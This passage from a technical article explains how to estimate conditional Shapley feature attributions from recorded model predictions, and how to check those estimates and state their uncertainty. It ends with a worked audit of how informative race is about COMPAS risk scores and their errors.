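The Gaussian method needed nearly 16 million runs of the model, because it used 250 draws for each of 254 subsets in each of 250 cases. These runs took about 35 minutes for this model but about three seconds for a linear model. Once fitted, the projection pursuit regressions explained all 250 cases in about half a second. Regression is therefore attractive when an organisation needs to explain many cases, while a reusable model of the data is better when it needs to explain many models.

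On the census data, fitting a separate regression for each of the 16,382 feature subsets took 35 days of processor time with boosted trees and 98 days with random forests. The enlarged table for the general surrogate method would have had 491 million rows, too many to fit in the available memory. An analyst with this many features would have to sample subsets or combine features into groups.

Olsen and colleagues used an early version of *shapr*, an R package for conditional Shapley values. Version 1.0, released in 2025, includes marginal draws, the three methods of Aas and colleagues, conditional inference trees, the autoencoder, and both separate and surrogate regression. It also has a method for purely categorical data and a companion Python package.

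### A network trained on synthetic explanations

Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) try to avoid fitting anything to the analyst's data. Their neural network, ExplainerPFN, takes a table of features and predictions and returns an attribution for each feature in each case. It builds on TabPFN, a network trained on many synthetic tables to predict a missing column in a new table.

Fonseca and Stoyanovich created the training data from hundreds of thousands of generated tables. To produce each table, they generated a random causal graph, gave each link a function such as a sine or a step, and fed random noise through the graph. They then chose some variables as features and another as a yes-or-no outcome, and trained a small neural network to predict the outcome. Finally, they used the SHAP software to calculate the Shapley values of that network's predictions.

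ExplainerPFN learned to predict these Shapley values from the features and predictions alone. For each value, it returns a probability distribution over many small ranges, and the estimate is the distribution's mean. A correction then rescales the estimates and divides any remaining gap equally among the features, so that the estimates add up to the difference between the case's prediction and the average. Because of the equal division, even a column of pure noise can get some credit.

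ExplainerPFN was tested on eleven real datasets with four to ten features. The reference values came from running SHAP on models trained on each dataset. For random forests, the correlation between ExplainerPFN's attributions and the reference values ranged from 0.10 for data on national flags to 0.90 for data on forged banknotes.

They also compared it with networks and forests that learned from a few reference explanations for the same model. The table shows the results for TabPFN, averaged over the eleven datasets.

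| Method | Reference explanations | Mean correlation | Datasets where ExplainerPFN did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExplainerPFN | 0 | 0.44 | – |
| TabPFN | 2 | 0.03 | 10 of 11 |
| TabPFN | 4 | 0.38 | 8 of 11 |
| TabPFN | 6 | 0.43 | 7 of 11 |
| TabPFN | 8 | 0.47 | 5 of 11 |
| TabPFN | 10 | 0.55 | 4 of 11 |

On average, ExplainerPFN was about as good as TabPFN given six to eight reference explanations, which is impressive because ExplainerPFN uses none. But with two examples, no method's correlation exceeded 0.41 on any dataset, so the results don't support Fonseca and Stoyanovich's claim that explainers can closely match SHAP values after seeing as few as two examples.

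ExplainerPFN also became less accurate as the number of features grew. In synthetic data with 50 features, the mean correlation fell to 0.13. Fonseca and Stoyanovich suggest that its attributions are most trustworthy with up to about eight features, but they can be inaccurate even then. In a case study of a model that predicted health insurance coverage from four features, the correlation was only 0.32. For one person, three of the four attributions had the wrong sign, including a large one for sex, an error that could reverse the conclusion of an audit.

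### What ExplainerPFN estimates

Fonseca and Stoyanovich describe their attributions as "true to the data", the phrase that Chen and colleagues use for conditional attributions. Fonseca and Stoyanovich's formula for the Shapley value uses the conditional expectation, but the Shapley values in their training data appear to be marginal. They calculated these values with standard SHAP methods, either exactly or by sampling feature orders. According to the SHAP documentation, the sampling method requires a *masker* to hide features. The usual masker for tables replaces hidden features with values from background data, without regard to the known features. Fonseca and Stoyanovich say they used the training data as this background in the insurance study. Their correction also assumes that features are independent, as marginal SHAP calculations often do.

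They average over possible models because models with identical predictions can have different Shapley values, so the data can't determine the right answer. This is true of marginal values but not of conditional ones, which supports the same conclusion.

Fonseca and Stoyanovich therefore seem to estimate the average marginal attribution over the models that could have produced the predictions, weighted by how often similar models occurred in training. This can differ a lot from informativeness. In the two-feature example with 90% agreement, the records contain all four combinations, which is enough to infer that the prediction always equals $X_1$. A perfectly trained network would return the marginal values for $(1,1)$, which are 0.5 and 0, while the conditional values are 0.3 and 0.2. If the features always agreed, averaging equally over the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ would give 0.25 for each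 feature, which matches the conditional values, but only because of the symmetry.

The tests can't show whether ExplainerPFN measures informativeness, because the reference values also came from standard SHAP. A high correlation shows that the method can often estimate how a model uses its inputs, which may help an engineer who can't query the model. The correlation isn't evidence that an auditor could use the method to find proxies, because marginal values are zero for any attribute that the model doesn't take as an input. The training data also contained no such attributes, since every feature in the synthetic tables was an input to the model.

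Cohort Shapley and regression both estimate conditional values from recorded predictions, without access to the model, although Fonseca and Stoyanovich say that conditional methods need this access and that theirs is the first to estimate Shapley-style attributions without it. Neither cohort Shapley nor regression depends on how closely the data resemble a collection of synthetic tables. A pretrained network could still make regression faster. For example, an analyst could give TabPFN the known features and the recorded predictions, then use it to predict the output for the case being explained. This would estimate $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ without training a new model for each subset.

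| Method | Access | Suitable data | Main cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate regressions | Recorded predictions | Any features, if not too many | Fitting $2^d - 2$ regressions | Each regression can follow the average prediction |
| Surrogate | Recorded predictions | Any features, with many cases | One long training run | One network can fit all subsets well |
| Gaussian or copula | Queries | Numerical features | Running the model | The features or their dependence are nearly Gaussian |
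| Empirical kernel | Queries | Numerical features, with enough similar cases | Running the model | Cases close on the known features have similar unknown ones |
| Conditional inference trees | Queries | Any features, if not too many | Fitting trees and running the model | Cases in the same group have similar unknown features |
| Autoencoder or energy-based model | Queries | Many features, with many cases | Training, then running the model | The network has learned the features' distribution |
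| ExplainerPFN (apparently marginal) | Recorded predictions | Up to about eight features | One pass through a pretrained network | The data and model resemble the synthetic examples |

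## Checking the estimates and stating their uncertainty

All of these estimators return a number for every feature, even if the records contain too few cases to support it. An estimate can be wrong because it reflects noise or because it misses real dependence, and the attributions can look reasonable in either case.

### When every value is unique

Suppose an analyst builds cohorts from exact matches, and each of the $d$ features has a different value in every case, as incomes recorded to the cent might. Once any feature is known, the only case left in the cohort is the one being explained. If $\bar f$ is the average prediction in the table,

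$$v(\emptyset) = \bar f, \qquad v(S) = f(x) \text{ for every non-empty } S.$$

In any order, the first feature to become known gets the whole difference $f(x) - \bar f$, and the others get zero. Each feature comes first in $(d-1)!$ of the $d!$ orders, a proportion of $1/d$, so every feature gets

$$\phi_j = \frac{f(x) - \bar f}{d}.$$

This holds for any model. If the prediction is 0.9, the average is 0.4 and there are ten features, each feature gets 0.05, even if the model uses only one of them and the other nine are noise.

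Sundararajan and Najmi derived this result and confirmed it in their diabetes data. The attributions for body mass index varied much more between patients than those for sex, but all the features got identical attributions after the researchers added a tiny amount of noise to the data. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) reports a simulation with Gaussian features in which exact matching gave an irrelevant feature as much credit as the other two.

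The problem also affects cohorts with more than one case, because the case being explained always stays in its cohort. Suppose a cohort contains this case and ten others, and a random yes-or-no feature removes five of the others. The case's weight in the average rises from 1/11 to 1/6. On average, this moves the cohort's mean towards the case's prediction by about 8% of the gap between that prediction and the mean of the others. If the feature removes 50 of 100 others instead, the shift is about 1%. The credit given to a noise feature therefore tends to be positive when the prediction is above average and negative when it is below, and sampling more orders doesn't remove this bias.

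### Too much credit or too little

Wider cohorts reduce this error but can hide real information. Suppose a model returns a single feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and cases count as similar if they differ by at most 0.5. For a case at 0.75, the cohort covers 0.25 to 1 and has an average prediction of 0.625. The average over all cases is 0.5, so the feature gets $0.625 - 0.5 = 0.125$, half the correct value. If all cases count as similar, it gets zero. Sundararajan and Najmi got different attributions with widths of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, and found no clear way to choose the width.

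Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, call an explanation *over-informative* if it gives credit for accidents of a limited dataset, and *under-informative* if it misses real dependence because of an unrealistic assumption. Let $v$ be the true conditional value function, $\hat v_n$ an estimate from $n$ cases, and $\hat v_\infty$ what the same method would return with unlimited data. The error in the Shapley values is then

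$$\phi(\hat v_n) - \phi(v) = \underbrace{\phi(\hat v_n) - \phi(\hat v_\infty)}_{\text{observation bias}} + \underbrace{\phi(\hat v_\infty) - \phi(v)}_{\text{structural bias}}.$$

A large observation bias makes an explanation over-informative, and a large structural bias makes it under-informative. The term "observation bias" is a little misleading, because this part of the error changes from sample to sample and includes random error. Simplifying an estimator usually reduces the observation bias and increases the structural bias.

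Their example of an under-informative explanation has two features that record the same quantity in different units, so that $x_1 = 2x_2$. The models $10x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 19x_2$ both equal $21x_2$ in every case that can occur. If both features average zero, the marginal Shapley values for the case $(2, 1)$ are 20 and 1 for the first model but 2 and 19 for the second. The conditional values are 10.5 for each feature in both models. The marginal values are wrong only if the analyst wanted to measure how informative each feature is.

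Zhao and colleagues then tested several methods on boosted-tree models of hourly bicycle rentals and census income. They first measured how often each method filled in the unknown features with values that don't fit the known ones. They trained a classifier to distinguish real cases from artificial ones, and counted a completed case as unrealistic if the classifier gave it a score below 0.3 for being real.

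| How the method fills in unknown features | Unrealistic cases, bicycle data | Unrealistic cases, census data |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal draws | 54% | 45% |
| One fixed baseline | 67% | 76% |
| A separate draw for each feature | 76% | 69% |
| Uniform random values | 87% | 90% |

These percentages depend on the classifier and its threshold, so they are more useful for comparing methods than for counting impossible cases.

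The next test used features that carry the same information. The bicycle data include the temperature and the "feels like" temperature (correlation 0.99), and the census data include weekly working time in both hours and minutes. All four methods in the table, and TreeSHAP, gave the temperature much more credit than the "feels like" temperature and gave the minutes none. A surrogate network gave the two temperatures similar credit. It also credited both hours and minutes, but not equally. Exact conditional values would be equal, so the surrogate's estimates were wrong. Zhao and colleagues attribute the error to structural bias, although limited data could also have contributed.

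In another test, surrogates were trained with an added noise feature that was usually close to 0 but was close to 10 in one case out of 1,000. At that rate, about 15 of the 15,379 bicycle training cases and 33 of the 32,561 census ones would have had values close to 10. The surrogates gave the noise feature high importance when it had one of these rare values. A surrogate can therefore fit well overall and still explain unusual cases poorly.

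Finally, they compared attributions from random samples of 10 to 10,000 cases with attributions from the full training set. The marginal values settled by about 1,000 cases. On the census data, the surrogate's values still had a much larger error than the others at 10,000 cases. The baseline method had no observation bias because it always fills in the same values, but it was among the methods that ignored the minutes, so attributions that stay the same with more data can still be wrong.

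### Three sources of uncertainty

When analysts report a margin of error, they should state which of these sources it covers:

| Source | What reduces it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Finite data | More cases | Standard errors or a bootstrap |
| Sampled feature orders | More orders | Variation between orders |
| Misspecified estimator | Better assumptions, bins or fit | Held-out error and comparison with other estimators |

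The mean prediction over a finite cohort of $m$ cases has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{m}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the predictions. In the two-feature example with 90% agreement, the prediction is 1 in 90% of the cases with $X_2 = 1$ and 0 in the rest, so the standard deviation is 0.3. With 44 such cases, the standard error is $0.3/\sqrt{44} \approx 0.045$, and an approximate 95% interval extends about 0.09 on each side of the estimate of 0.9.

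An attribution depends on differences between cohorts that share cases, so their errors partly cancel. When a cohort of $m_0$ cases narrows to $m_1$, the standard error of the change in its mean is about

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_1} - \frac{1}{m_0}}$$

if the predictions vary equally among the cases that stay and those that leave. Suppose the table contains 88 cases, of which 44 have $X_2 = 1$. Learning $X_2$ first raises the mean by about 0.4, with a standard error of 0.032. Learning $X_2$ last adds exactly zero, so the Shapley value of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.016.

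With more features, it's easier to use a *bootstrap*, which estimates how much the attributions would vary if the analyst had drawn a different sample. The ordinary bootstrap has four steps:

1. Draw $n$ rows at random from the $n$ rows of the table, allowing repeats.
2. Recompute the cohort averages, or refit the regressions, and calculate the attributions for the same case.
3. Repeat this, for example, 1,000 times.
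4. Use the standard deviation of each feature's attributions as its standard error, and the middle 95% of them as an interval.

For cohorts, this has the drawback that about 37% of the new samples leave out the case being explained, and some cohorts may be empty. Mase and colleagues therefore use the *Bayesian bootstrap*, which keeps every row but changes its weight:

1. Draw a random weight $w_i$ for each row from an exponential distribution with mean 1.
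2. Replace each cohort average with the weighted average $\sum w_i f(x_i) / \sum w_i$, and calculate the attributions.
3. Repeat with new weights, then summarise the results as before.

No row ever gets a weight of exactly zero, so the cohorts are never empty and the method works even for one person's attributions.

Both bootstraps account for the uncertainty from having finite data if the rows are a random sample of the population. They hold the model fixed, so they don't account for how it might have changed with different training data. An interval for one person also doesn't account for the analyst choosing that person because their attribution was extreme, a limitation Mase and colleagues acknowledge in their own analysis.

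For a given table and estimator, the standard error from sampling orders is the standard deviation of a feature's changes across orders, divided by the square root of the number of orders. If that standard deviation is 0.1, then 1,000 orders give a standard error of about 0.003. A bootstrap that reuses the same orders in every resample measures only how the data affect the estimate from those orders. If it draws new orders for each resample, the spread includes variation from both the data and the sampling of orders.

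Better sampling methods can reduce this error. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) fit a simple function to a sample of entries from the value function and calculate that function's Shapley values exactly. They then correct the result using the differences between the function and the sampled entries. Across eight datasets, they report errors up to 11 times lower than with ordinary order sampling. But their method takes the value function as given, so if the estimate of $v$ is wrong, it approaches the wrong Shapley values more quickly.

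Bootstrapping and sampling more orders can't show that the cohorts are too narrow. In the earlier example, ten features have unique values, the prediction is 0.9 and the average is 0.4. With 1,000 cases and a standard deviation of 0.3 in the predictions, the Bayesian bootstrap gives each feature an interval of about 0.048 to 0.052. Only the overall average varies across bootstrap samples, because every other cohort contains one case. If the model uses only one feature and the rest are noise, the correct values are 0.5 for that feature and zero for the others, all far outside these intervals.

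### A sequence of checks

**Held-out error.** The analyst fits the estimator to some cases and holds out the rest. For each held-out case, the analyst hides a random subset of features and compares the estimated value function with the recorded prediction. As with regression, the true conditional expectation has the lowest expected squared error, and any other estimate's expected error is higher by its average squared distance from that expectation. The analyst usually doesn't know the lowest possible error, but it cancels when subtracting one estimator's error from another's on the same cases. In the two-feature example with only $X_2$ known, the correct estimates of 0.9 and 0.1 have an expected squared error of 0.09. Marginal draws always give an estimate of 0.5, which has an expected squared error of 0.25. The difference of 0.16 is the square of the 0.4 distance between 0.5 and each correct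 estimate.

The cases must be held out because exact matching on unique values would otherwise have zero error for every non-empty subset. With held-out cases, the same method finds no matches, so analysts using cohorts should also report how often a case has no match.

Errors should be reported separately for small and large subsets, because an average can hide a poor fit for one size. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* notes that estimates can be inaccurate when many features are known. If every entry of the value function has an error of at most $\epsilon$, every Shapley value has an error of at most $2\epsilon$. A low average error does not guarantee this accuracy for an unusual case.

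One check is to add a random feature that is independent of all the others and isn't an input to the model. Its attribution should be zero. The analyst can create one by shuffling an existing column, which keeps the values but assigns them to cases at random. Repeating this many times shows how large an attribution noise can produce. The shuffled column needs to be as detailed as the features being checked. If every real feature has unique values, a random yes-or-no column will get almost no attribution, while a shuffled copy of a real column will get as much as the others. This check can detect estimates that overstate how informative features are, but not ones that understate it, because an estimator that returns the overall average for every subset would pass.

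One check is to add a copy of a known feature, which should get the same attribution as the original. The other attributions may change, because copies split credit. The check can show that a regression or surrogate has failed to learn that two features carry the same information, as in the census example. It's less useful for cohorts, because a copy with the same bins never changes a cohort, so the two attributions are always equal. Giving the copy different bins shows how much the binning affects the result.

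An analyst can check an attribution estimate by repeating it with different bins or another estimator. If a feature's attribution changes sign with five bins instead of three, the data don't support a claim about its sign. Large differences between estimators also suggest that the estimates may be unreliable. Agreement is reassuring only if the estimators make different assumptions.

The attributions should add up to the difference between the case's prediction and the average. A gap can reveal a programming error or cohorts that are too wide. In the earlier example with a width of 0.5, the attribution was 0.125 but the difference was 0.25. A correct sum doesn't show that the credit went to the right features, because many methods force the sum to be correct, and it is also correct for every sampled order whose last cohort contains only the case being explained.

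The checks are useful together because each type of error passes some of them:

| Check | Exact matches on unique values | Cohorts that include everyone | Marginal draws with dependent features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out error | Fails: no matches | Fails: no better than the overall average | Fails: higher than necessary |
| Random feature | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Copy | Passes | Passes | Fails |
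| Other bins or estimators | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Sum | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The random feature here is a shuffled column, and the copy isn't an input to the model.

### Testing whether an attribution is zero

Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, describe a model that supports medical diagnosis and gives a patient's age, blood pressure, weight and height Shapley values of 0.30, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.20. A doctor can't tell from these numbers alone which features to call important. They propose a statistical test for each feature $j$ and each subset $S$ of other features. Its null hypothesis is

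$$f(\tilde X_{S \cup \{j\}}) \overset{d}{=} f(\tilde X_S),$$

where $\tilde X_S$ keeps the patient's values for the features in $S$ and draws the others from their distribution given those values. The symbol $\overset{d}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same distribution. In words, once we know the features in $S$, learning $x_j$ doesn't change the distribution of predictions we should expect.

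If the null hypothesis is true, the feature's contribution to $S$ is zero, because equal distributions have equal means. But a zero contribution doesn't always imply the null hypothesis. In the earlier insurance example, learning $x_2 = 10$ leaves the expected premium at 50 but makes the possible premiums more extreme, so the contribution is zero and the null hypothesis is false. If the model predicts only 0 or 1, the mean determines the distribution, so a zero contribution implies the null hypothesis for that subset. A Shapley value of zero still doesn't imply the null hypothesis, because positive and negative contributions can cancel.

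For binary classification, Teneggi and colleagues prove that each contribution gives lower and upper bounds on the expected p-value of its test. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.) They also prove that the Shapley value gives an upper bound on the expected p-value for an overall null hypothesis. The test requires the conditional distribution of the features and the ability to run the model, so an analyst who has only recorded predictions can't use it directly.

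That analyst can run a similar test within a cohort. After removing the case being explained, the analyst compares the predictions of cases that match it on feature $j$ with those of cases that don't. The analyst then shuffles the "match" and "no match" labels many times and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the original one. Comparing full distributions instead of averages can detect a change in spread as well as in the mean.

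With ten features, each feature's contribution can be tested with 512 subsets of the other nine, and a 5% threshold would produce about 26 false positives per feature if every null hypothesis were true. A small cohort may give a high p-value only because it has too few cases to detect a difference, while a very large cohort can give a low p-value for a negligible contribution. The analyst should therefore choose a few subsets in advance and report the size of each contribution with its p-value.

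### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. The second column applies it to estimates of informativeness made from recorded predictions.

| Checklist item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The model's version, and whether the predictions are probabilities, log odds or classes |
| Features | Every feature in the explanation, its bins or groups, and whether the model takes it as an input |
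| Reference distribution | Which cases the table contains and which population they represent |
| Value function | That it is conditional, and how the analyst estimated it |
| Sampling design | Whether the Shapley values are exact or come from sampled orders |
| Axioms | What the values add up to, and that unused inputs can get credit |
| Approximation and uncertainty | The number of orders, the random seed, the intervals and the sources they cover |
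| Sanity checks | Results for random features and copies |
| Faithfulness or stability | Held-out error, and results with other bins or estimators |
| Known failure modes | The smallest cohort sizes, redundant features and any unusual cases |

Two items on Sarpong and Commey's list need adapting. The sanity checks they recommend replace the model's weights with random values or retrain it on shuffled labels, which isn't possible with recorded predictions, but the analyst can shuffle the predictions among the cases instead. The Shapley values still have to add up to the difference between the case's new prediction and the average, so they won't all be zero, but each feature's contribution when it becomes known first should be close to zero. If exact matching leaves only the case itself, this contribution will remain large. Many of the faithfulness measures change the model's inputs, so they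 test mechanical dependence. Held-out error is a better test of informativeness.

A complete technical report can still mislead a reader who doesn't know what the attributions mean. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) want providers to attach a card explaining in plain language which conclusions are valid. Their example for a rejected loan applicant recommends increasing her savings to 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that this will work as long as she doesn't open a checking account, but may not if her job or number of dependants changes.

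Another card helps a doctor interpret SHAP values from a model that predicts heart disease. It shows the values for the 50 patients most similar to the one whose prediction is being explained, so the doctor can see whether the values are stable. It also shows how much the prediction changes when only the patient's age changes. If this change differs greatly from the pattern in the SHAP values, the doctor shouldn't use that pattern to predict how the model responds to age.

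Günther and colleagues use marginal SHAP values, so a card for informativeness would need different content. It should still show whether similar cases have similar attributions, but it should describe what we learn from a feature instead of how the model responds to it. For a lender's model, part of the card might read:

> Among 2,000 recorded applicants, the 44 in your postcode area had an average risk score 0.12 higher than the overall average (95% interval: 0.03 to 0.21). The interval reflects uncertainty from the limited number of applicants, but not from the choice of postcode areas. This difference doesn't show that the model uses your postcode, or that moving house would change your score.

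## Auditing a proprietary risk score from data to conclusion

Courts across the United States use COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) explains that COMPAS draws on up to 137 variables from a questionnaire. Its developer, Northpointe, keeps the formula secret. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica matched the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrests and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people. Northpointe disputed this. Mase and colleagues applied cohort Shapley values to ProPublica's records to measure how informative race is about the scores and their errors. They couldn't run the model, and race wasn't one of its inputs.

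### From court records to 120 cells

COMPAS rates each defendant from 1 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. The audit treats a rating of 5 or more as a prediction that the defendant will reoffend ($\hat y = 1$) and a lower rating as a prediction that they won't ($\hat y = 0$). The outcome $y$ is 1 if police arrested the defendant for another crime within two years. Of the 6,172 pretrial defendants in the data, Mase and colleagues kept the 5,278 who were Black or White, and described each with five features:

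| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Race | Black, White |
| Gender | Male, female |
| Age | Under 25, 25–45, over 45 |
| Prior arrests | 0, 1–3, 4–6, 7–10, more than 10 |
| Current charge | Felony, not a felony |

Two defendants are similar on a feature if they have the same level. The levels combine into $2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 5 \times 2 = 120$ cells, with an average of 44 defendants each.

Some cells must differ considerably from that average. A feature's values must average zero over all the defendants, and the published values for gender do so only if about 80% of the defendants are men. The 60 cells for women therefore hold about 17 defendants each on average, and the 60 for men about 71. Some combinations must be much rarer, such as a woman under 25 with more than ten prior arrests. If half of all defendants with a given combination of features get a high-risk prediction, the share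 in a cell of 44 has a standard error of about 0.08, compared with 0.25 in a cell of four. Values for individuals in small cells are therefore unreliable. Averages over large groups are more reliable because errors in different cells tend to cancel.

Everyone in a cell also gets the same attributions, because the cohorts depend only on the five levels. So the audit can produce at most 120 different attributions for race, however many defendants there are.

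### What race adds to the prediction and its errors

Race had a positive Shapley value for every Black defendant and a negative one for every White defendant. This is weaker evidence than 5,278 independent results would be, partly because defendants share cells and partly because race contributes the same amount for everyone in a racial group when it is the first feature observed.

We can work out that first contribution from an earlier version of the analysis, in which Mase and colleagues listed the average values of all five features. For the prediction, these add up to 0.098 for Black defendants and $-0.148$ for White defendants. Each sum is the difference between the group's share of high-risk predictions and the overall share, so the two groups' shares are about 25 percentage points apart. If race were the only feature, its values would equal these sums. With five features, race comes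 first in a fifth of the orders, and those orders alone give every Black defendant about 0.02 and every White defendant about $-0.03$.

The audit also explains the residual, $y - \hat y$. This is 1 for a *false negative*, when someone reoffends despite a low-risk prediction, and $-1$ for a *false positive*, when someone with a high-risk prediction doesn't reoffend. It is 0 when the prediction is correct. The average values for the residual were:

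| Defendants | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| All Black | $-0.036$ | $0.001$ |
| All White | $0.054$ | $-0.001$ |
| Black men | $-0.037$ | $0.018$ |
| Black women | $-0.031$ | $-0.083$ |
| White men | $0.058$ | $0.023$ |
| White women | $0.042$ | $-0.082$ |

Learning that a defendant is Black therefore lowers the expected residual, and learning that a defendant is White raises it. The difference between the groups is somewhat larger among men. Averaged over all men or all women, the value of race is close to zero because the values for the two groups cancel. For women, gender matters more than race, so an audit of race alone would have missed the larger effect.

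Mase and colleagues computed intervals by reweighting the records 1,000 times with the Bayesian bootstrap. The average value of race for the residual was significantly negative for Black defendants and significantly positive for White defendants, among both men and women. They plotted the intervals but did not give the endpoints. The intervals were wider for one Black defendant they examined individually, as we would expect. None of these intervals accounts for the choice of age groups or of 5 as the point at which to split the ratings.

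Mase and colleagues also report average residuals of $-0.035$ for Black defendants and $0.054$ for White defendants. These are almost identical to the values for race, which would mean that the other four features explain none of the gap between the groups. But in the earlier version, the five features' values for the residual add up to different totals, so one set of figures probably contains an error.

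### How a yes-or-no prediction creates residuals

Mase and colleagues say that, by this measure, Black defendants offend less than predicted. A score that means exactly the same for both groups can produce this pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't show that COMPAS exaggerates Black defendants' risk.

Suppose that 60% of defendants are Black and that a score has only two levels. Of the defendants with a high score, 70% reoffend, whatever their race. Of those with a low score, 30% do. The groups differ only in how many people have a high score:

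| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 60% | 35% |
| Reoffend | 54% | 44% |
| Reoffend, among those with a high score | 70% | 70% |
| Average residual | $-0.06$ | $0.09$ |

Everyone with a high score gets a prediction of 1, but only 70% of them reoffend, so their average residual is $-0.3$. For those with a low score, it is $0.3$. The average for Black defendants is therefore $0.6 \times (-0.3) + 0.4 \times 0.3 = -0.06$. It is negative because 60% of Black defendants have a high score, so their predictions include more false positives than false negatives.

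The example also shows how additivity links the three quantities. Half of all defendants have a high score, and half reoffend. For a Black defendant, learning race first raises the expected outcome by 0.04 and the expected prediction by 0.10, so it changes the expected residual by $0.04 - 0.10 = -0.06$. For a White defendant, the first two changes are $-0.06$ and $-0.15$, so the expected residual rises by $0.09$. The same subtraction works for Shapley values.

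Once we know the score, race gives us no more information about the residual. If race and the score are the only two features, race gets half of its first contribution, or $-0.03$ for Black defendants and $0.045$ for White defendants. The audit found $-0.036$ and $0.054$. Its results therefore don't establish that COMPAS overestimates the risk of Black defendants relative to White defendants with the same rating. A more direct test would compare how often Black and White defendants with the same rating reoffend. In this example, the yes-or-no conversion could explain the negative residuals for women only if women had high scores more often than men.

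The sign of race's value also depends on where the analyst splits the ratings. If the cut-off were so high that nobody got a high-risk prediction, every residual would equal the outcome. Learning that a defendant is Black would then raise the expected residual by 0.04 in the example, instead of lowering it by 0.06.

### The dispute over error rates

ProPublica based its charge of bias on two error rates. The *false positive rate*, the share of people who didn't reoffend who had a high-risk prediction, was higher for Black defendants. The *false negative rate*, the share of people who did reoffend who had a low-risk prediction, was higher for White defendants. Northpointe's researchers objected that fairness should concern how often people with the same prediction reoffend.

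The two-level example satisfies Northpointe's standard, since 70% of high-risk predictions are correct in both groups. Yet its false positive rate is 39% for Black defendants and 19% for White defendants, and its false negative rate is 22% and 44%. We can see why by writing $p$ for the share of a group that reoffends, PPV for the share of its high-risk predictions that are correct, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates. Correct high-risk predictions make up $p(1 - \text{FNR})$ of the group. Multiplying by $(1 - \text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ gives the false positives, and dividing by the share who don't reoffend gives

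$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same PPV but different values of $p$, they can't also have the same false positive and false negative rates unless the predictions are perfect. In the Broward County data, Black defendants were rearrested at a higher rate than White defendants, so no adjustment to an imperfect score could have satisfied both sides.

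Mase and colleagues attributed these errors to the features in two ways. They first treated false positives and false negatives separately, giving each defendant a 1 if the error occurred and a 0 otherwise. They also used the residual, which is the false-negative number minus the false-positive number, so race's value for the residual is its value for false negatives minus its value for false positives. Race usually worked against Black defendants, but for a few defendants it had the opposite effect. These exceptions included a Black woman and a White woman who were both under 25, had four to six prior arrests and faced a felony charge. Few defendants are likely to share this combination of features, so the exception may be noise.

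In the second analysis, they used only defendants who hadn't reoffended and explained which of them had a high-risk prediction, then did the equivalent for those who had reoffended. Analyzing the two groups separately distinguished the races clearly and showed a greater disadvantage for Black defendants. The first method understates the difference in false positives because it also reflects how many people in each racial group didn't reoffend and so could be false positives. In the two-level example, false positives make up 18% of all Black defendants and 10.5% of all White defendants, a ratio of 1.7. Among those who didn't reoffend, the ratio is 2.1.

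Raskutti and colleagues describe fairness criteria as different ways in which a protected attribute should be irrelevant. Four of these criteria show how little one finding about race settles:

| Criterion | Race is irrelevant if | In the COMPAS data |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | It is independent of the prediction | Not satisfied, with a gap of about 25 points |
| Equalized odds | It is independent of the prediction among people with the same outcome | Not satisfied, because the error rates differ |
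| Individual fairness | Changing the recorded race doesn't change the prediction for a similar person | Satisfied in this narrow sense, because race isn't an input |
| Counterfactual fairness | Setting race wouldn't change the distribution of predictions | Unknown |

The audit measures how far the scores are from meeting the first criterion. Its second analysis of errors measures how far they are from meeting the second criterion. Northpointe's standard isn't in the table because it concerns whether race is informative about the outcome once we know the prediction.

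### Whether COMPAS uses race or its proxies

COMPAS doesn't take race as an input, but its score could still depend on answers that act as proxies for race, such as how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above minimum wage. The cohort analysis doesn't show whether the score uses such proxies or tracks race only because it uses age and criminal history.

Rudin and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities. They assumed that the raw score, which determines the rating from 1 to 10, is a sum of terms for age, age at first arrest and several groups of questions, and that the terms for the questions can't be negative. The lowest score at any age should then belong to someone with no criminal history, whose score reflects only the effect of age. These lowest scores fell by about 0.056 per year of age until 33 and more slowly afterwards.

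They subtracted this curve from everyone's score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history and age, with and without race. Adding race reduced the error of all four kinds of model they tried, but only slightly. For boosted trees, the root mean square error fell from 0.521 to 0.506. Rudin and colleagues hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. If both boosted models were close to the best possible, learning a defendant's race typically changed the expected score by $\sqrt{0.521^2 - 0.506^2} \approx 0.12$, about as much as a two-year age difference does for a young defendant.

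This is compatible with the cohort results. Rudin and colleagues measured what race adds when age and criminal history are already known, while a Shapley value also includes what race adds before they are known. They also used exact ages, whereas the audit uses ProPublica's three age groups. On their curve, the age term is about 0.87 higher for a 25-year-old than for a 45-year-old, but the audit puts both in the same group. In an earlier version of their paper, Rudin and colleagues note that Black defendants in the data tend to be younger than White defendants. Race can therefore get credit for age differences within a group.

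Neither analysis can rule out that COMPAS uses proxies for race. Rudin and colleagues lacked the 12 questionnaire items about work and education and the ten about substance abuse. They criticise other researchers for explaining COMPAS with only a few of its inputs, because a recorded feature can get credit for the effect of an unrecorded one. This is a strong objection to claims about how COMPAS works, but not to claims about how informative a feature is, which don't require knowing all the inputs.

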